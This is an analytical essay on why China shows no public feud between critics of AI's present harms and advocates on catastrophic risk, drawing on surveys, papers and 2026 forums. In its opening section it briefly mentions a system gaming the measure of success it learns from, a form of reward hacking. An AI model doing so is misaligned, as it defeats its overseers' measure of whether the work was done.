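# Why China has no public rivalry between critics of AI's present harms and advocates on its catastrophic risks

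## What is the public rivalry that China is said to lack?

Public argument about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States and Britain has two main parties, which have often attacked each other. Harms critics, usually called the AI ethics camp in English, worry mainly about damage that AI already does, such as discrimination, surveillance and worse working conditions. Risk advocates, called the AI safety camp, worry mainly that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, including a loss of human control over the technology. Their gravest concerns are existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Chinese experts voice both kinds of concern, but no comparable quarrel between them is visible from outside. The English-speaking quarrel is narrower than its reputation suggests, so explaining its absence in China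 requires a fairly exact description of it.

The two sides have different origins. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the safety side to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who asked what would happen if machines became far more intelligent than people. A 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned part of that worry into engineering questions, such as how to stop a system from gaming the measure of success it learns from. The ethics side grew out of research on biased data and the social study of technology, and its basic question is whose interests a system serves once it is in use.

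### The letter of March 2023

The quarrel became obvious with the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If they would not, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The letter asked whether people should build nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and whether to risk losing control of civilisation. It also asked about propaganda and lost jobs. It proposed new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic content, audits, and legal liability for harm that AI causes. The letter has 31,810 signatures.

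The Future of Life Institute's open letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, to support its claim that AI poses profound risks. Bender, Gebru and their co-author Margaret Mitchell objected within days. Mitchell argued in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (31 March 2023) that the letter set priorities that benefit the institute's supporters, and that ignoring active harms is "a privilege that some of us don't have". Bender and Gebru criticised the letter on Twitter, where Bender called some of its claims "unhinged". Shiri Dori-Hacohen, another researcher whose work the letter cited, objected that AI does not need human-level intelligence to make climate change or nuclear war more dangerous.

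The Future of Life Institute replied the same day in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), which listed discrimination, misinformation, damage to workers and environmental harm as deeply concerning, and added that these and the longer-term dangers "are not mutually exclusive challenges". The institute's president, Max Tegmark, told Reuters much the same. Publicly, then, the two sides agreed that present harms matter, but they disagreed about how much weight to give them relative to the longer-term dangers, and about whose interests the talk of catastrophe served.

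The dispute became more hostile over the following months. In May leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In June the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", a line quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 article that disagrees with them. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, collected each side's complaints about the other. Harms critics described risk advocates as a rich, homogeneous circle whose warnings also advertise the AI companies. Risk advocates complained that their opponents insulted them instead of arguing, and that fixing bias while ignoring uncontrollable AI might amount to rearranging deck chairs on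 the Titanic. The subject was sensitive enough that Bristow and colleagues withheld some of their references, partly to protect individuals, and thanked their helpers without naming them.

### The distraction argument

Many of the harms critics' complaints rest on the claim that talk of future catastrophe draws attention, money and regulation away from present harms. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rebuilt this distraction argument from press articles and blog posts. In their version it has two premises:

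1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment; technology executives come to dominate public discussion of AI policy while they argue for regulating themselves; companies steer discussion towards future risks; and politicians aim their bills at future systems.
2. If the talk has these effects, it distracts from the real harm AI does today.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so the argument depends on whether they are true. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. They grant that funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, but think the success of ChatGPT explains both the money and the spread of fears about existential risk. They point out that executives also dominated policy debates in tobacco and energy, usually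 by playing risks down. On legislation, they cite California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risk from the largest models.

Their more philosophical objection is that attention is not always zero-sum. The second premise assumes that one worry can gain attention only if another loses it, but someone alarmed about extinction may start to look at many ways AI does damage. A rule against a present harm may also lower a future risk. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs remain. Removing bias from training data, for example, may do little against a system that pursues its own goals.

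This is a decent case against the argument in its strong form, with two weaknesses. Much of the evidence shows that attention to present harms held steady or grew while talk of extinction spread, which cannot tell us how much more it would have grown otherwise. And the four effects are all about companies and politicians, whereas Roytburg and Miller state the argument as one about finite talent, funding and attention, which is the version that researchers meet in their own careers. Attention can stretch in a way that a grant budget in a given year cannot. (One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, though the argument stands or falls without reference to that.)

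Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the part of the argument that concerns ordinary readers. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 9,300 participants in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as an existential threat. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Depending on the study, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how much it would matter.

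Headlines about AI's existential risks raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of immediate harms mostly did not fall, as they would have if worry about existential risks displaced worry about immediate ones. In the first study, the capability rating for immediate harms rose by 0.18. In the second study, however, people who had read the existential-risk headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed significance after correction for the number of tests (adjusted p = 0.051). The larger third study found no such drop. Participants also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

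That survey is good evidence of what people think after reading five headlines. But harms critics were complaining mostly about what ministers, editors and funders do over several years, and no survey of this kind can settle that. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, makes the same distinction. It treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention are affected.

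### How far apart the two fields are

Roytburg and Miller measured the distance between the camps by looking at who writes papers with whom. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, covering machine learning, language processing, and AI ethics and security. They searched these for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to remove papers that matched a term but weren't about either subject. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Papers with terms from only one list counted as "pure" safety or "pure" ethics, and just 9.5 per cent had terms from both. They then took the 4,564 authors with at least two papers and linked co-authors in a network.

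In that co-authorship network, 83.1 per cent of the links joined authors in the same field, more than chance would produce. The two fields were also less connected than chance would produce. A chain of five or fewer links connected 16.9 per cent of the pairs made up of a safety author and an ethics author, compared with 21.5 per cent when the field labels were shuffled at random.

Roytburg and Miller call this a schism, which somewhat overstates the division. By their count, 51 per cent of the 4,564 authors were "mixed", meaning they had used terms from both lists in their work. They also stress that the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58.0 per cent of the shortest routes between the fields. But the figure is still 52.9 per cent when the labels are shuffled, so most of that concentration reflects how co-authorship normally works, with a few prolific people linked to many others.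 The sample also leaves out preprints, where much safety research first appears.

The two fields work apart, but they rarely confront each other in their papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, gathered 3,555 papers from both fields, including preprints. They had a language model grade how each paper dealt with the other field, and checked 272 of the gradings by hand. The model graded 95.4 per cent of the papers as disengaged, meaning that they never mentioned the other field or mentioned it only in passing. Only 32 papers, fewer than one in a hundred, openly confronted it, including 1.48 per cent of ethics papers and 0.34 per cent of safety papers.

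The quarrel of 2023 took place in open letters, in newspapers and on Twitter, and barely appeared in research papers. A shortage of open attacks in Chinese journals would therefore not, by itself, make China unusual.

### Were there ever two camps?

Bristow and colleagues describe the camps mainly to argue that the division is false. People disagree about how soon AI will do most paid work, whether powerful models should be open to all, and whether AI companies hold too much power, but their answers do not divide them clearly into two camps. Open-source developers, security professionals and enthusiasts for faster progress fit neither camp. The supposed enemies both think poorly of the companies' sense of responsibility and support many of the same rules.

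Some of those involved in the exchange over the letter did not fit neatly into either camp. Dori-Hacohen objected to the letter, but she had co-written the paper it cited on present-day AI as a contributor to existential risk. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute joined the campaign group Encode Justice in another open letter, which asked for three American policies to address both current and future harms.

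The objection is right about what people believe, and it is a reason not to try to assign each Chinese scientist to a camp. It is weaker against the idea of a rivalry. People with mixed views can still side with one camp when asked to sign a letter, and Bristow and colleagues accept that the stereotypes shape public debate and strain trust between researchers. The comparison with China is better based on how groups behave than on what their members believe.

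### Four tests

On that basis, a public rivalry exists where four conditions hold together:

1. There are two recognisable groups. Participants and onlookers can say roughly who belongs to each, by name or by label, even if many individuals sit in between.
2. The criticism is mutual. Members of each group find fault with the other group and its priorities. A complaint that nobody answers is not a rivalry, and neither is a disagreement about a technical result.
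3. The venue is public: a newspaper, an open letter, social media, a conference that outsiders can follow. A bitter row in a closed meeting does not count.
4. There is a contested prize, something scarce that both groups want. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe the Western divide as a struggle over attention, public awareness, preparedness and funding.

The events of 2023 meet all four conditions, some more clearly than others. The groups had names and partly separate conferences and careers, and they argued in public. Each side criticized the other, but not equally: in the Reuters report, the harms critics attack while the letter's defenders are mostly conciliatory, and some of the sharper replies appeared on blogs and forums. The prize is the least certain condition. Both sides behaved as if attention and money were scarce, but the evidence so far does not show how much one side lost when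 the other gained. Because the conditions can fail separately, "no rivalry in China" could describe several different situations, from a single community with no camps to two camps that argue in private.

### Anquan and lunli

Chinese vocabulary makes it hard to identify the two groups in China. Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security. Sheehan (2024) notes in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that in discussions of AI it can refer to catastrophic risks, the cybersecurity of models or the control of politically sensitive content. One Chinese standard for generative AI, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists more than thirty *anquan* risks, including algorithmic bias and answers to questions about China's political system. The word for ethics, *lunli* (伦理), is also broad. In 2021 an expert committee of China's science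 ministry issued six "Ethical Norms" for AI, one of which is that AI must always stay under human control. In English, that would be a safety demand. A Chinese official can therefore classify discrimination under safety and loss of control under ethics, and a reader cannot tell from either word alone which of the two Western concerns the official has in mind.

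## Is it really absent in China, and what do Chinese experts argue about instead?

The March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development divided English-speaking researchers. Chinese scientists signed it too, a Beijing research centre polled people about it, and a state newspaper published an endorsement. Opinion in China was also divided, but mostly over whether a pause was possible or worthwhile. Complaints there that fear of catastrophe was distracting from present harms are hard to find.

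### How China received the pause letter

Several signatories interviewed for the South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others* gave a wide mix of reasons. Cai Hengjin of Wuhan University thought that "we only have a couple of years" before AI outgrew people's imagination, and that people could not simply pray that a smarter machine would keep its compassion for humans. A signatory named Zhang wanted the big companies to coordinate their work and expected many people to lose their jobs, though he did not agree with everything in the letter. Zhao, of the company Tricorder, disliked the trend of using ChatGPT to grade research papers because it meant that AI had begun to judge human work. Alfonso Ngan, an associate dean at the University of Hong Kong, was thinking about homework and assessment, and said the university would ask students not to use ChatGPT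 for a semester while it settled a policy.

In the United States, some of these people would have sounded like the letter's critics. In China and Hong Kong they signed it.

In April 2023, an opinion piece in China Daily, a state-owned English-language newspaper, argued for pressing a "suspension button" on giant AI systems. But the founder of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 shrugged off the call for a pause, according to a headline in the South China Morning Post, which also reported that practitioners accused the letter calling for it of sowing fear.

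The best evidence on opinion beyond the signatories is the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence's *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023), a survey by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and three co-authors. By 4 April they had anonymous answers to an online questionnaire from 566 people across most Chinese provinces. On the pause itself, the main answers were:

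- 27.39 per cent supported the letter's own request, which covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4.
- 5.65 per cent wanted a six-month pause on all research into large models.
- 30.57 per cent opposed a pause.
- 29.51 per cent did not believe a pause would be effective.

Quoting only the 5.65 per cent (32 people) makes the respondents look much less worried than they were, because a third of them wanted some kind of pause.

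Zeng and colleagues also asked whether an "ethics, safety, and governance framework" should be mandatory for every large model used in social services, and 90.81 per cent said yes. So did 82.66 per cent of those who opposed the pause. Among people who worked on large models, 45.71 per cent opposed the pause and 81.43 per cent supported the framework. (Zeng and colleagues also describe the 45.71 per cent as a share of all the pause's opponents, but the arithmetic only works for the share of large-model workers, who seem to have numbered about 70.)

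The result on the framework is limited evidence that the Chinese see no conflict between ethics and safety, because respondents could only accept or reject the framework as a whole. They could not say that one part mattered more than another, or that money for one should come out of the other. The sample is also a problem, since Zeng and colleagues do not indicate that they drew it at random, and 92.05 per cent of respondents already knew about giant AI models. Zeng was hardly neutral either, since he had signed the letter himself, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that warns of extinction from AI, notes in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

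In their written comments, respondents who wanted a pause worried about opaque models, misuse and unemployment, and also about the enslavement or destruction of humanity. Some opponents thought a pause would be "just a show". Others considered large models so overrated that the fears were "meaningless", and a few thought national investment should not favour such models. This last group was concerned with how limited funding is spent, but they objected that large models would not lead to real intelligence, which is a reason to fund different AI research rather than work on discrimination.

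For comparison, the Jamestown Foundation's *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* cites a May 2023 poll estimating that 51 per cent of American adults supported a pause and 25 per cent opposed one. The difference between the two surveys is suggestive at best, because the American poll was meant to represent all adults, while Zeng's respondents were unusually familiar with the technology.

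### Hype, waste and jobs

Chinese experts are willing to criticise the enthusiasm for AI. *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu, 2025) lists many examples. It appeared in *China Brief*, a journal of the Jamestown Foundation, a think tank in Washington.

Many of the critics think China expects too much of large language models. Mei Hong, a professor at Peking University and former president of the China Computer Federation, complained that people exaggerate isolated successes and so promise too much. Zhu Songchun, dean of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, called the field "exciting on the surface, but chaotic when it comes to substance". Even Sun Weimin, chief engineer of China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, said that large models were overhyped and some way from being real tools of production. William Hannas and three co-authors at CSET surveyed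 this criticism in *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, published in January 2025, which Fu recommends.

Zhu's argument, like the distraction argument, is that one subject is taking attention from another. He said that public opinion had marginalised basic research by concentrating on large models. Fu also cites experts who think the obsession with AI has diverted attention from blockchain and supply-chain technology. But in each of these complaints the neglected subject is another technology rather than the people whom AI already harms. Zhu also has a stake in the debate, since he directs a state-backed programme to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental work.

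Some Chinese experts also complain that provinces waste money on AI. Pan Helin, an economist on an expert committee of the industry ministry, warned that local governments were supporting new industries blindly and risked creating overcapacity. Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences said that provinces had no need to duplicate each other's projects and could end up with bad debts if they did. Officials in Guangxi, which plays a small part in Chinese AI, had declared that their province "cannot be absent" from the sector. Xi Jinping raised a similar concern in July 2025, when he asked officials whether every province should really be developing AI, computing power and electric cars.

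The dispute over jobs comes closest to what critics of AI's present harms discuss in English. Cai Fang, a labour economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, linked the rapid spread of industrial robots to lost jobs and said that technological progress "does not have a trickle down effect on employment". Nie Huihua of Renmin University argued that AI benefits business owners and not workers. Huang Yiping of Peking University pointed to Samsung's nearly unmanned factories and feared that workers might be unable to earn a stable income. Li Tao of Beijing Normal University wanted an "employment-first" strategy, with better unemployment insurance and pensions. On the other side are optimists such as Ji Mo, chief China economist at DBS Bank, who expects AI to offset part of the cost of an ageing population. In Fu's account, none of the economists blames scientists who warn of catastrophe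 for the neglect of workers.

Experts also disagree about China's chances of catching up with the United States in AI. In January 2026, figures from Alibaba, Tencent and the model developer Zhipu publicly warned that those chances were slim (Semafor, *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening*, 2026). In June, a manager from Alibaba's cloud business told a conference in Shenzhen that Chinese models were only "100 days behind" (South China Morning Post, 2026). The same article included warnings that Chinese AI companies looked overvalued.

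Fu goes too far in calling scepticism about large models the prevailing consensus. The claim rests on a survey that Zeng's centre published on 12 March 2023, before China had its first AI chatbot, and Fu concedes that some experts may have changed their minds since. About three weeks later, in the centre's survey on the pause letter, 86.04 per cent of respondents expected large models to be good for society. Fu's examples do show that a professor, an economist or even a regulator's chief engineer can say in the press that China is getting AI wrong.

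Most of these critics attack a tendency without naming anyone who shows it. Pan blamed "local governments", Zhu criticised the field as a whole, and Mei objected to overpromising without saying who had done it. If Chinese experts usually argue this way in public, a lack of named attacks between harms critics and risk advocates may have little to do with AI specifically. However, Fu chose the quotations to show what the sceptics think, so they are not a fair sample of how Chinese experts argue.

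### Speed against caution

The Chinese disagreement closest to the Western quarrel is about how fast AI should advance. Zeng Yi has long been on the cautious side. He told the United Nations Security Council that AI might cause human extinction in the short term as well as the long term. In February 2026 he discussed the dangers of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) with a commentator from the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. China Daily published the interview in English as *Superintelligence development* (2026), under a headline that continued "Better slow than sorry". Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, has also spoken of "existential risks" from large models.

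Several prominent scientists would rather speed up safety work than slow down the rest of AI development. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on the Logogram blog, traces how Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, came to this view. Huang signed the 2023 letter. In a 2025 interview, he said that people should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear because it is too sharp. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposed a "45° law" under which safety and capability improve at the same rate, so that a line plotting one against the other rises at 45 degrees. The essay questions how much Huang's position means in practice, since his academy has produced little safety research. It gives Zhou's laboratory more credit.

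Gong Ke, who runs a Chinese research institute on AI development strategy, puts more weight on development. On 13 October 2026 about 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to coordinate safeguards and incident reporting for AI systems capable of cyberattacks. Two weeks later the business magazine Caixin published an interview with Gong, *对话龚克* (2026) ("A conversation with Gong Ke"), under a headline saying that failing to develop AI would be the greatest danger. The headline's word for danger is the negative of *anquan*. Gong said that nobody should stand still while demanding absolute safety. He recommended building ethical rules into the engineering of models and monitoring the models throughout their life. He dealt with safety and ethics in a single answer, as parts of the same engineering job, which illustrates why the Western labels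 are hard to apply.

### The Hong Kong forum of December 2026

Gong repeated much of this on 2 December 2026 at the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum, which the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology held with Tsinghua University and the National University of Singapore. Two days earlier, the heads of the American AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, had published essays saying that their firms had slowed internal development in recent months. Amodei wanted legislation to include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little human involvement. The *South China Morning Post* reported the Chinese response on 3 December. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) and *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026)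 relayed the newspaper's account.

Gao Wen, who heads Shenzhen's Peng Cheng Laboratory and sits on a national committee that advises on AI strategy, said, "Development is paramount." He opposed restrictions that hold back AI "simply because of one concern or another" and wanted regulators to concentrate on making systems trustworthy. But he accepted restrictions on systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. These are roughly the systems that risk advocates fear, so Gao accepted much of their reason for wanting a general slowdown even though he rejected the slowdown itself.

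According to Kanchwala, Gong said that evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI, rather than powerful figures with vested interests. He compared AI with civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with innovation, and described it as an engineering system that people build, not an uncontrollable force of nature. He also wanted companies to have a duty to report incidents. The aviation comparison implies a demanding standard, since regulators certify an airliner before it carries passengers. They can do that because engineers know a great deal about how aircraft fail.

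Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University who moderated the discussion, was more cautious. He warned that the companies building the leading models may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they have set for it. If he is right, Gao's proposal has a serious problem, because a regulator would struggle to identify the systems that will exceed their design limits if their developers cannot. The warning also weakens Gong's comparison, since engineers understand how aircraft fail better than anyone yet understands how advanced models fail. In the published accounts, Xue does not press the point against Gao or Gong, and neither answers it. The panellists agreed that the industry is already dealing with recursive self-improvement.

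They also agreed that China and the United States could work together on safety. After Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met in Washington in September, the two governments had announced a dialogue on AI risks and a mechanism for notifying each other of AI incidents. By December it was unclear whether either was operating. Gong suggested the two countries begin by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident and which incidents companies must report. Gao said cooperation would speed up progress and conflict would hurt both sides.

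The forum was at least the start of a public argument about catastrophic risk among senior Chinese experts, but the argument was over how fast to develop AI. In the published accounts, nobody says that fear of runaway systems distracts from discrimination, surveillance or bad working conditions, and the people the speakers criticise are the heads of American companies.

Mainland readers may not have learned that there was any disagreement at the forum. Xie (2026) covered it for the state news agency Xinhua in *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理* ("Experts gather in Hong Kong to discuss global AI governance"). The overseas edition of the *People's Daily* ran its own report, which also appeared as Legal Daily's *"2026人工智能合作与治理国际论坛"在香港举行* (2026) ("The forum opens in Hong Kong"). Both reports quote university leaders and Hong Kong's justice secretary on cooperation, responsible development and the city's role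 as a bridge to the world. Neither mentions Gao, Gong, Xue or the question of slowing down. The absence of conflict in Chinese state press coverage is therefore poor evidence that experts agree.

### The nearest things to a counter-example

The clearest counter-example would be a Chinese critic of AI's present harms who publicly accused Chinese colleagues of exaggerating existential risk. Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, has made some of the arguments such a critic would make. Before ChatGPT, he described the unreliability of AI as "an immediate worry rather than a long-term concern", and he pointed to biased algorithms and deepfakes. In a 2022 speech he said people had expected to lose control of machines only once the machines became about as intelligent as humans, but "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary".

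An American harms critic could have used that line to dismiss worries about superintelligence. Zhang Bo used it to ask for strict evaluation and for supervision of AI from research through to use. As *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* presents him, he treats today's faults as an early form of the control problem, and he does not attack anyone for worrying about its later forms. (He is also chief scientist of a company that sells security for AI systems, so he has some reason to stress the danger.)

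Lee Kai-Fu, the former head of Google in China, moved from one set of concerns to the other without any public break. He used to concentrate on social problems such as deepfakes and bias. By late November 2023, according to Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024), he was proposing that at least a fifth of AI researchers work on safety. The same Shanghai magazine reported that one state-backed association, the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, announced a project on aligning AI with human values in October 2023 and set up a working group on AI ethics that December.

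Some Chinese commentators do argue that warnings of catastrophe serve the people who give them, but they direct the charge at Americans. In June 2026 a research institute at Fudan University pointed out, in *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), that Anthropic had reportedly filed to go public, at a valuation of nearly a trillion dollars, only days before it called on the major laboratories to slow down or pause. Gong's remark about vested interests is similar, as is the claim by experts in Qi's *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (2026) that both sides of the American debate want to contain China. American critics of AI's present harms said similar things about the 2023 letter. The Chinese commentators don't accuse Zeng Yi, Andrew Yao or any other Chinese scientist of self-interest.

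This restraint is unlikely to come from ignorance of the Western quarrel. Chinese AI researchers, especially younger ones, follow the arguments on X and other foreign platforms, according to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*. The essay also cautions that prominent Chinese figures generally avoid contradicting Party guidelines, though they have considerable freedom where the leadership has not settled on a view. It describes the scientists' proposals as seeming not to have been through hard public debate. That is one foreign reader's judgement, but it is what one would expect if colleagues seldom criticised each other's ideas about risk in public.

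Brian Tse and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, might be expected to know whether a divide exists in China. Ng told Sixth Tone that scientists in China and abroad already seemed to agree, to some extent, that the risks from AGI need attention. This leaves open how far Chinese scientists agree among themselves. In the Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), an interview with both of them, Ng was responding to influential voices who claimed that China does not care about AI risk. Someone answering that claim has little reason to dwell on divisions within China. The interviewer, Wendell Wallach, said he had met Tse at forums on both AI ethics and AI safety, in China and elsewhere. That fits the picture of a single overlapping community, but it is only an anecdote.

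### What exactly is missing

China plainly meets the venue condition, one of the four conditions for a public rivalry. Experts disagree about AI both in newspapers and at open conferences, even if the state press leaves out some of their disagreements.

A public rivalry needs two recognisable groups, and China clearly has only one, the advocates on catastrophic risk. Some of them signed open letters, and in 2023 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence gave them a full day of its annual conference to discuss the dangers of AGI. The people who worry about present harms are harder to see as a group. They include labour economists, computer scientists and a regulator's engineers, and they share no label that would set them apart from risk advocates. The label "AI ethics" doesn't do so, because Zeng Yi, who warns of extinction, runs a centre with those words in its name.

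Money for safety research in China has been short, so safety and ethics researchers could in principle compete for it. Fu Jie, a researcher at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, told Sixth Tone in early 2024 that he spent less than 30 per cent of his time on safety, partly for lack of funds. But he wanted more support from industry and better career rewards, and did not complain that work on ethics was taking the money.

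Of the conditions for a rivalry, mutual criticism is the one most clearly missing in China, at least in the press. A newspaper search would miss arguments on WeChat or Weibo, where a few angry posts would not be surprising. Those posts would amount to a rivalry only if members of the other group replied in kind and onlookers could tell the sides apart.

Chinese experts worry in public about both present harms and catastrophe, and they disagree openly about hype, spending, jobs and speed. But no sustained public exchange has come to light in which recognisable Chinese harms critics and risk advocates accuse each other of taking attention or resources from more important problems.

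## Do limits on independent organisations explain it?

Independent organisations conducted much of the quarrel over the 2023 pause letter. The Future of Life Institute wrote the letter and defended it. Timnit Gebru, one of its leading critics, had founded the Distributed AI Research Institute in 2021 with money from American foundations, and the institute published the critics' joint reply. Organisations like these can keep an argument going long after news coverage fades, because they pay people to write reports and talk to journalists. They also give each side a name. Because they need grants, they have something to compete for.

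China permits few independent organisations. On this explanation, Chinese experts hold both sets of concerns but lack the organisations that would turn their differences into a public rivalry. The limits may also restrict critics of present harms more than advocates on catastrophic risks, in which case the critics never form a side.

### Registering a Chinese organisation

China had about 878,700 registered "social organisations" at the end of 2024, according to the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL). These include membership associations, service providers and foundations. But many of the associations and foundations were created by the government or keep close ties with it.

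A membership association is the natural form for a campaign or a learned society. Founders who want one must follow the State Council's *Regulations on the Registration and Management of Social Organizations* (1998), which China's cabinet has since amended. The main steps are:

1. Find a sponsor, meaning a government department (or a body the government has authorised) that is responsible for the association's field. The sponsor has to approve the application, and it supervises the association afterwards.
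2. Gather at least 50 individual members or 30 member organisations, along with premises, full-time staff and funds of 100,000 yuan for a national association or 30,000 for a local one.
3. Apply to the civil affairs authorities, who have sixty days to decide. Until they agree, the founders may do nothing except prepare.

The first step, finding a sponsor, is the hardest. The regulations don't oblige any department to sponsor a group, and a department that sponsors a troublesome one is held responsible for it. ICNL reports that sponsors were especially hard to find for groups without government connections in sensitive fields such as labour and legal aid.

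The regulations require registrars to refuse an association if another with the same or a similar scope already exists in the area and they see no need for a second, a clause kept in the 2016 text. If a city already had an association for AI ethics and governance, founders of a new one devoted to catastrophic risk would have to persuade officials that its work was different, even though *anquan* (safety or security) and *lunli* (ethics) overlap heavily in official use. The clause therefore favours one broad association for each subject over two narrow ones that might oppose each other. This is an inference from the wording, and no case of officials using the clause against an AI group has come to light.

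Supervision continues after registration. The Ministry of Civil Affairs' annual inspection rules, in force since January 2026, require associations to report on their activities, leaders, funding and Communist Party work. An association that acts outside its charter can be warned, ordered to replace the manager responsible or, in serious cases, stripped of its registration.

Easier registration would probably have helped risk advocates more than harms critics. In 2018 the ministry published a draft that would have let four kinds of organisation register without a separate sponsor: trade associations, science and technology associations, charities and community groups. A society for AI safety research could have passed as a science and technology association, but a group defending workers against their employers' software would have had trouble fitting any category. According to ICNL, the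 draft has not been on the ministry's legislative agendas since 2024. The cabinet revised the regulations in March 2026, but Xinhua's *Chinese premier signs decree to revise regulations on registration administration* (2026) describes changes to the rules on mergers, closures and debts, not easier registration.

### Raising money at home

The Charity Law of 2016 made fundraising somewhat easier for organisations that had managed to register. After two years of operation they could apply for permission to raise money from the public, which only a few bodies, mostly close to the government, had previously been allowed to do. The law also promised donors better tax treatment.

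The legislature amended the Charity Law in December 2023, with effect from September 2024. Article 4 now puts charity work "under the leadership of the Communist Party of China", in China Daily's translation, *Charity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023). According to CECC's *Civil Society* (2024), a report by a United States government commission on China, charities must also report any cooperation with foreign organisations, and registered groups find it harder to help unregistered ones raise money. The fundraising restriction hurts small groups in sensitive fields most, because they are the least likely to have registered.

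The law's list of charitable purposes includes science, education, health and pollution control. It does not name labour rights or discrimination, which would have to qualify under a general clause on "other public interest activities". A Chinese foundation could fund research on controlling advanced AI as science, but to fund lawsuits against biased hiring software it would have to persuade officials that they served the public interest.

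### The law on overseas NGOs

The law on overseas non-governmental organisations (NGOs), in force since 1 January 2017, blocked most of the foreign funding that might have made up for the lack of Chinese sponsors. It put foreign non-profits under the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, while domestic ones stayed under the civil affairs authorities. The law also treats groups from Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan as overseas.

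*Navigating the Evolving Foreign NGO Regulatory Landscape in China* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes two legal ways for foreign NGOs to work in mainland China. The first is to open a permanent office. The parent organisation must have been active abroad for at least two years, obtain the consent of a Chinese sponsor from an official list, and then register with the provincial police. Sponsors often hesitate, partly because they worry about liability for what the foreign organisation does. The second is to run a temporary activity of up to a year with a Chinese partner, which files the plans with the police at least fifteen days ahead. The partner must be a state body, an official mass organisation, a public institution such as a university, or a registered social organisation, so companies do not qualify.

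The law also bars Chinese organisations and individuals from taking money from an overseas NGO that has used neither route, or acting as its agent. An American foundation therefore cannot simply send a grant to a few critics in Beijing, as it could to critics in London.

Overseas NGOs can still open offices in China. They had 728 registered there in March 2026, including 62 opened in 2025, the most in five years. Access is easiest for business and technology groups. Since January 2026, the authorities in Lin-gang, a special zone in Shanghai, have been able to sponsor economic and technology groups themselves, and they offer to repay half the cost of some events. Groups in other fields get only help with approaching the relevant provincial department. A foreign AI safety institute could plausibly present itself as a technology group, but a foreign women's rights organisation could hardly do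 so.

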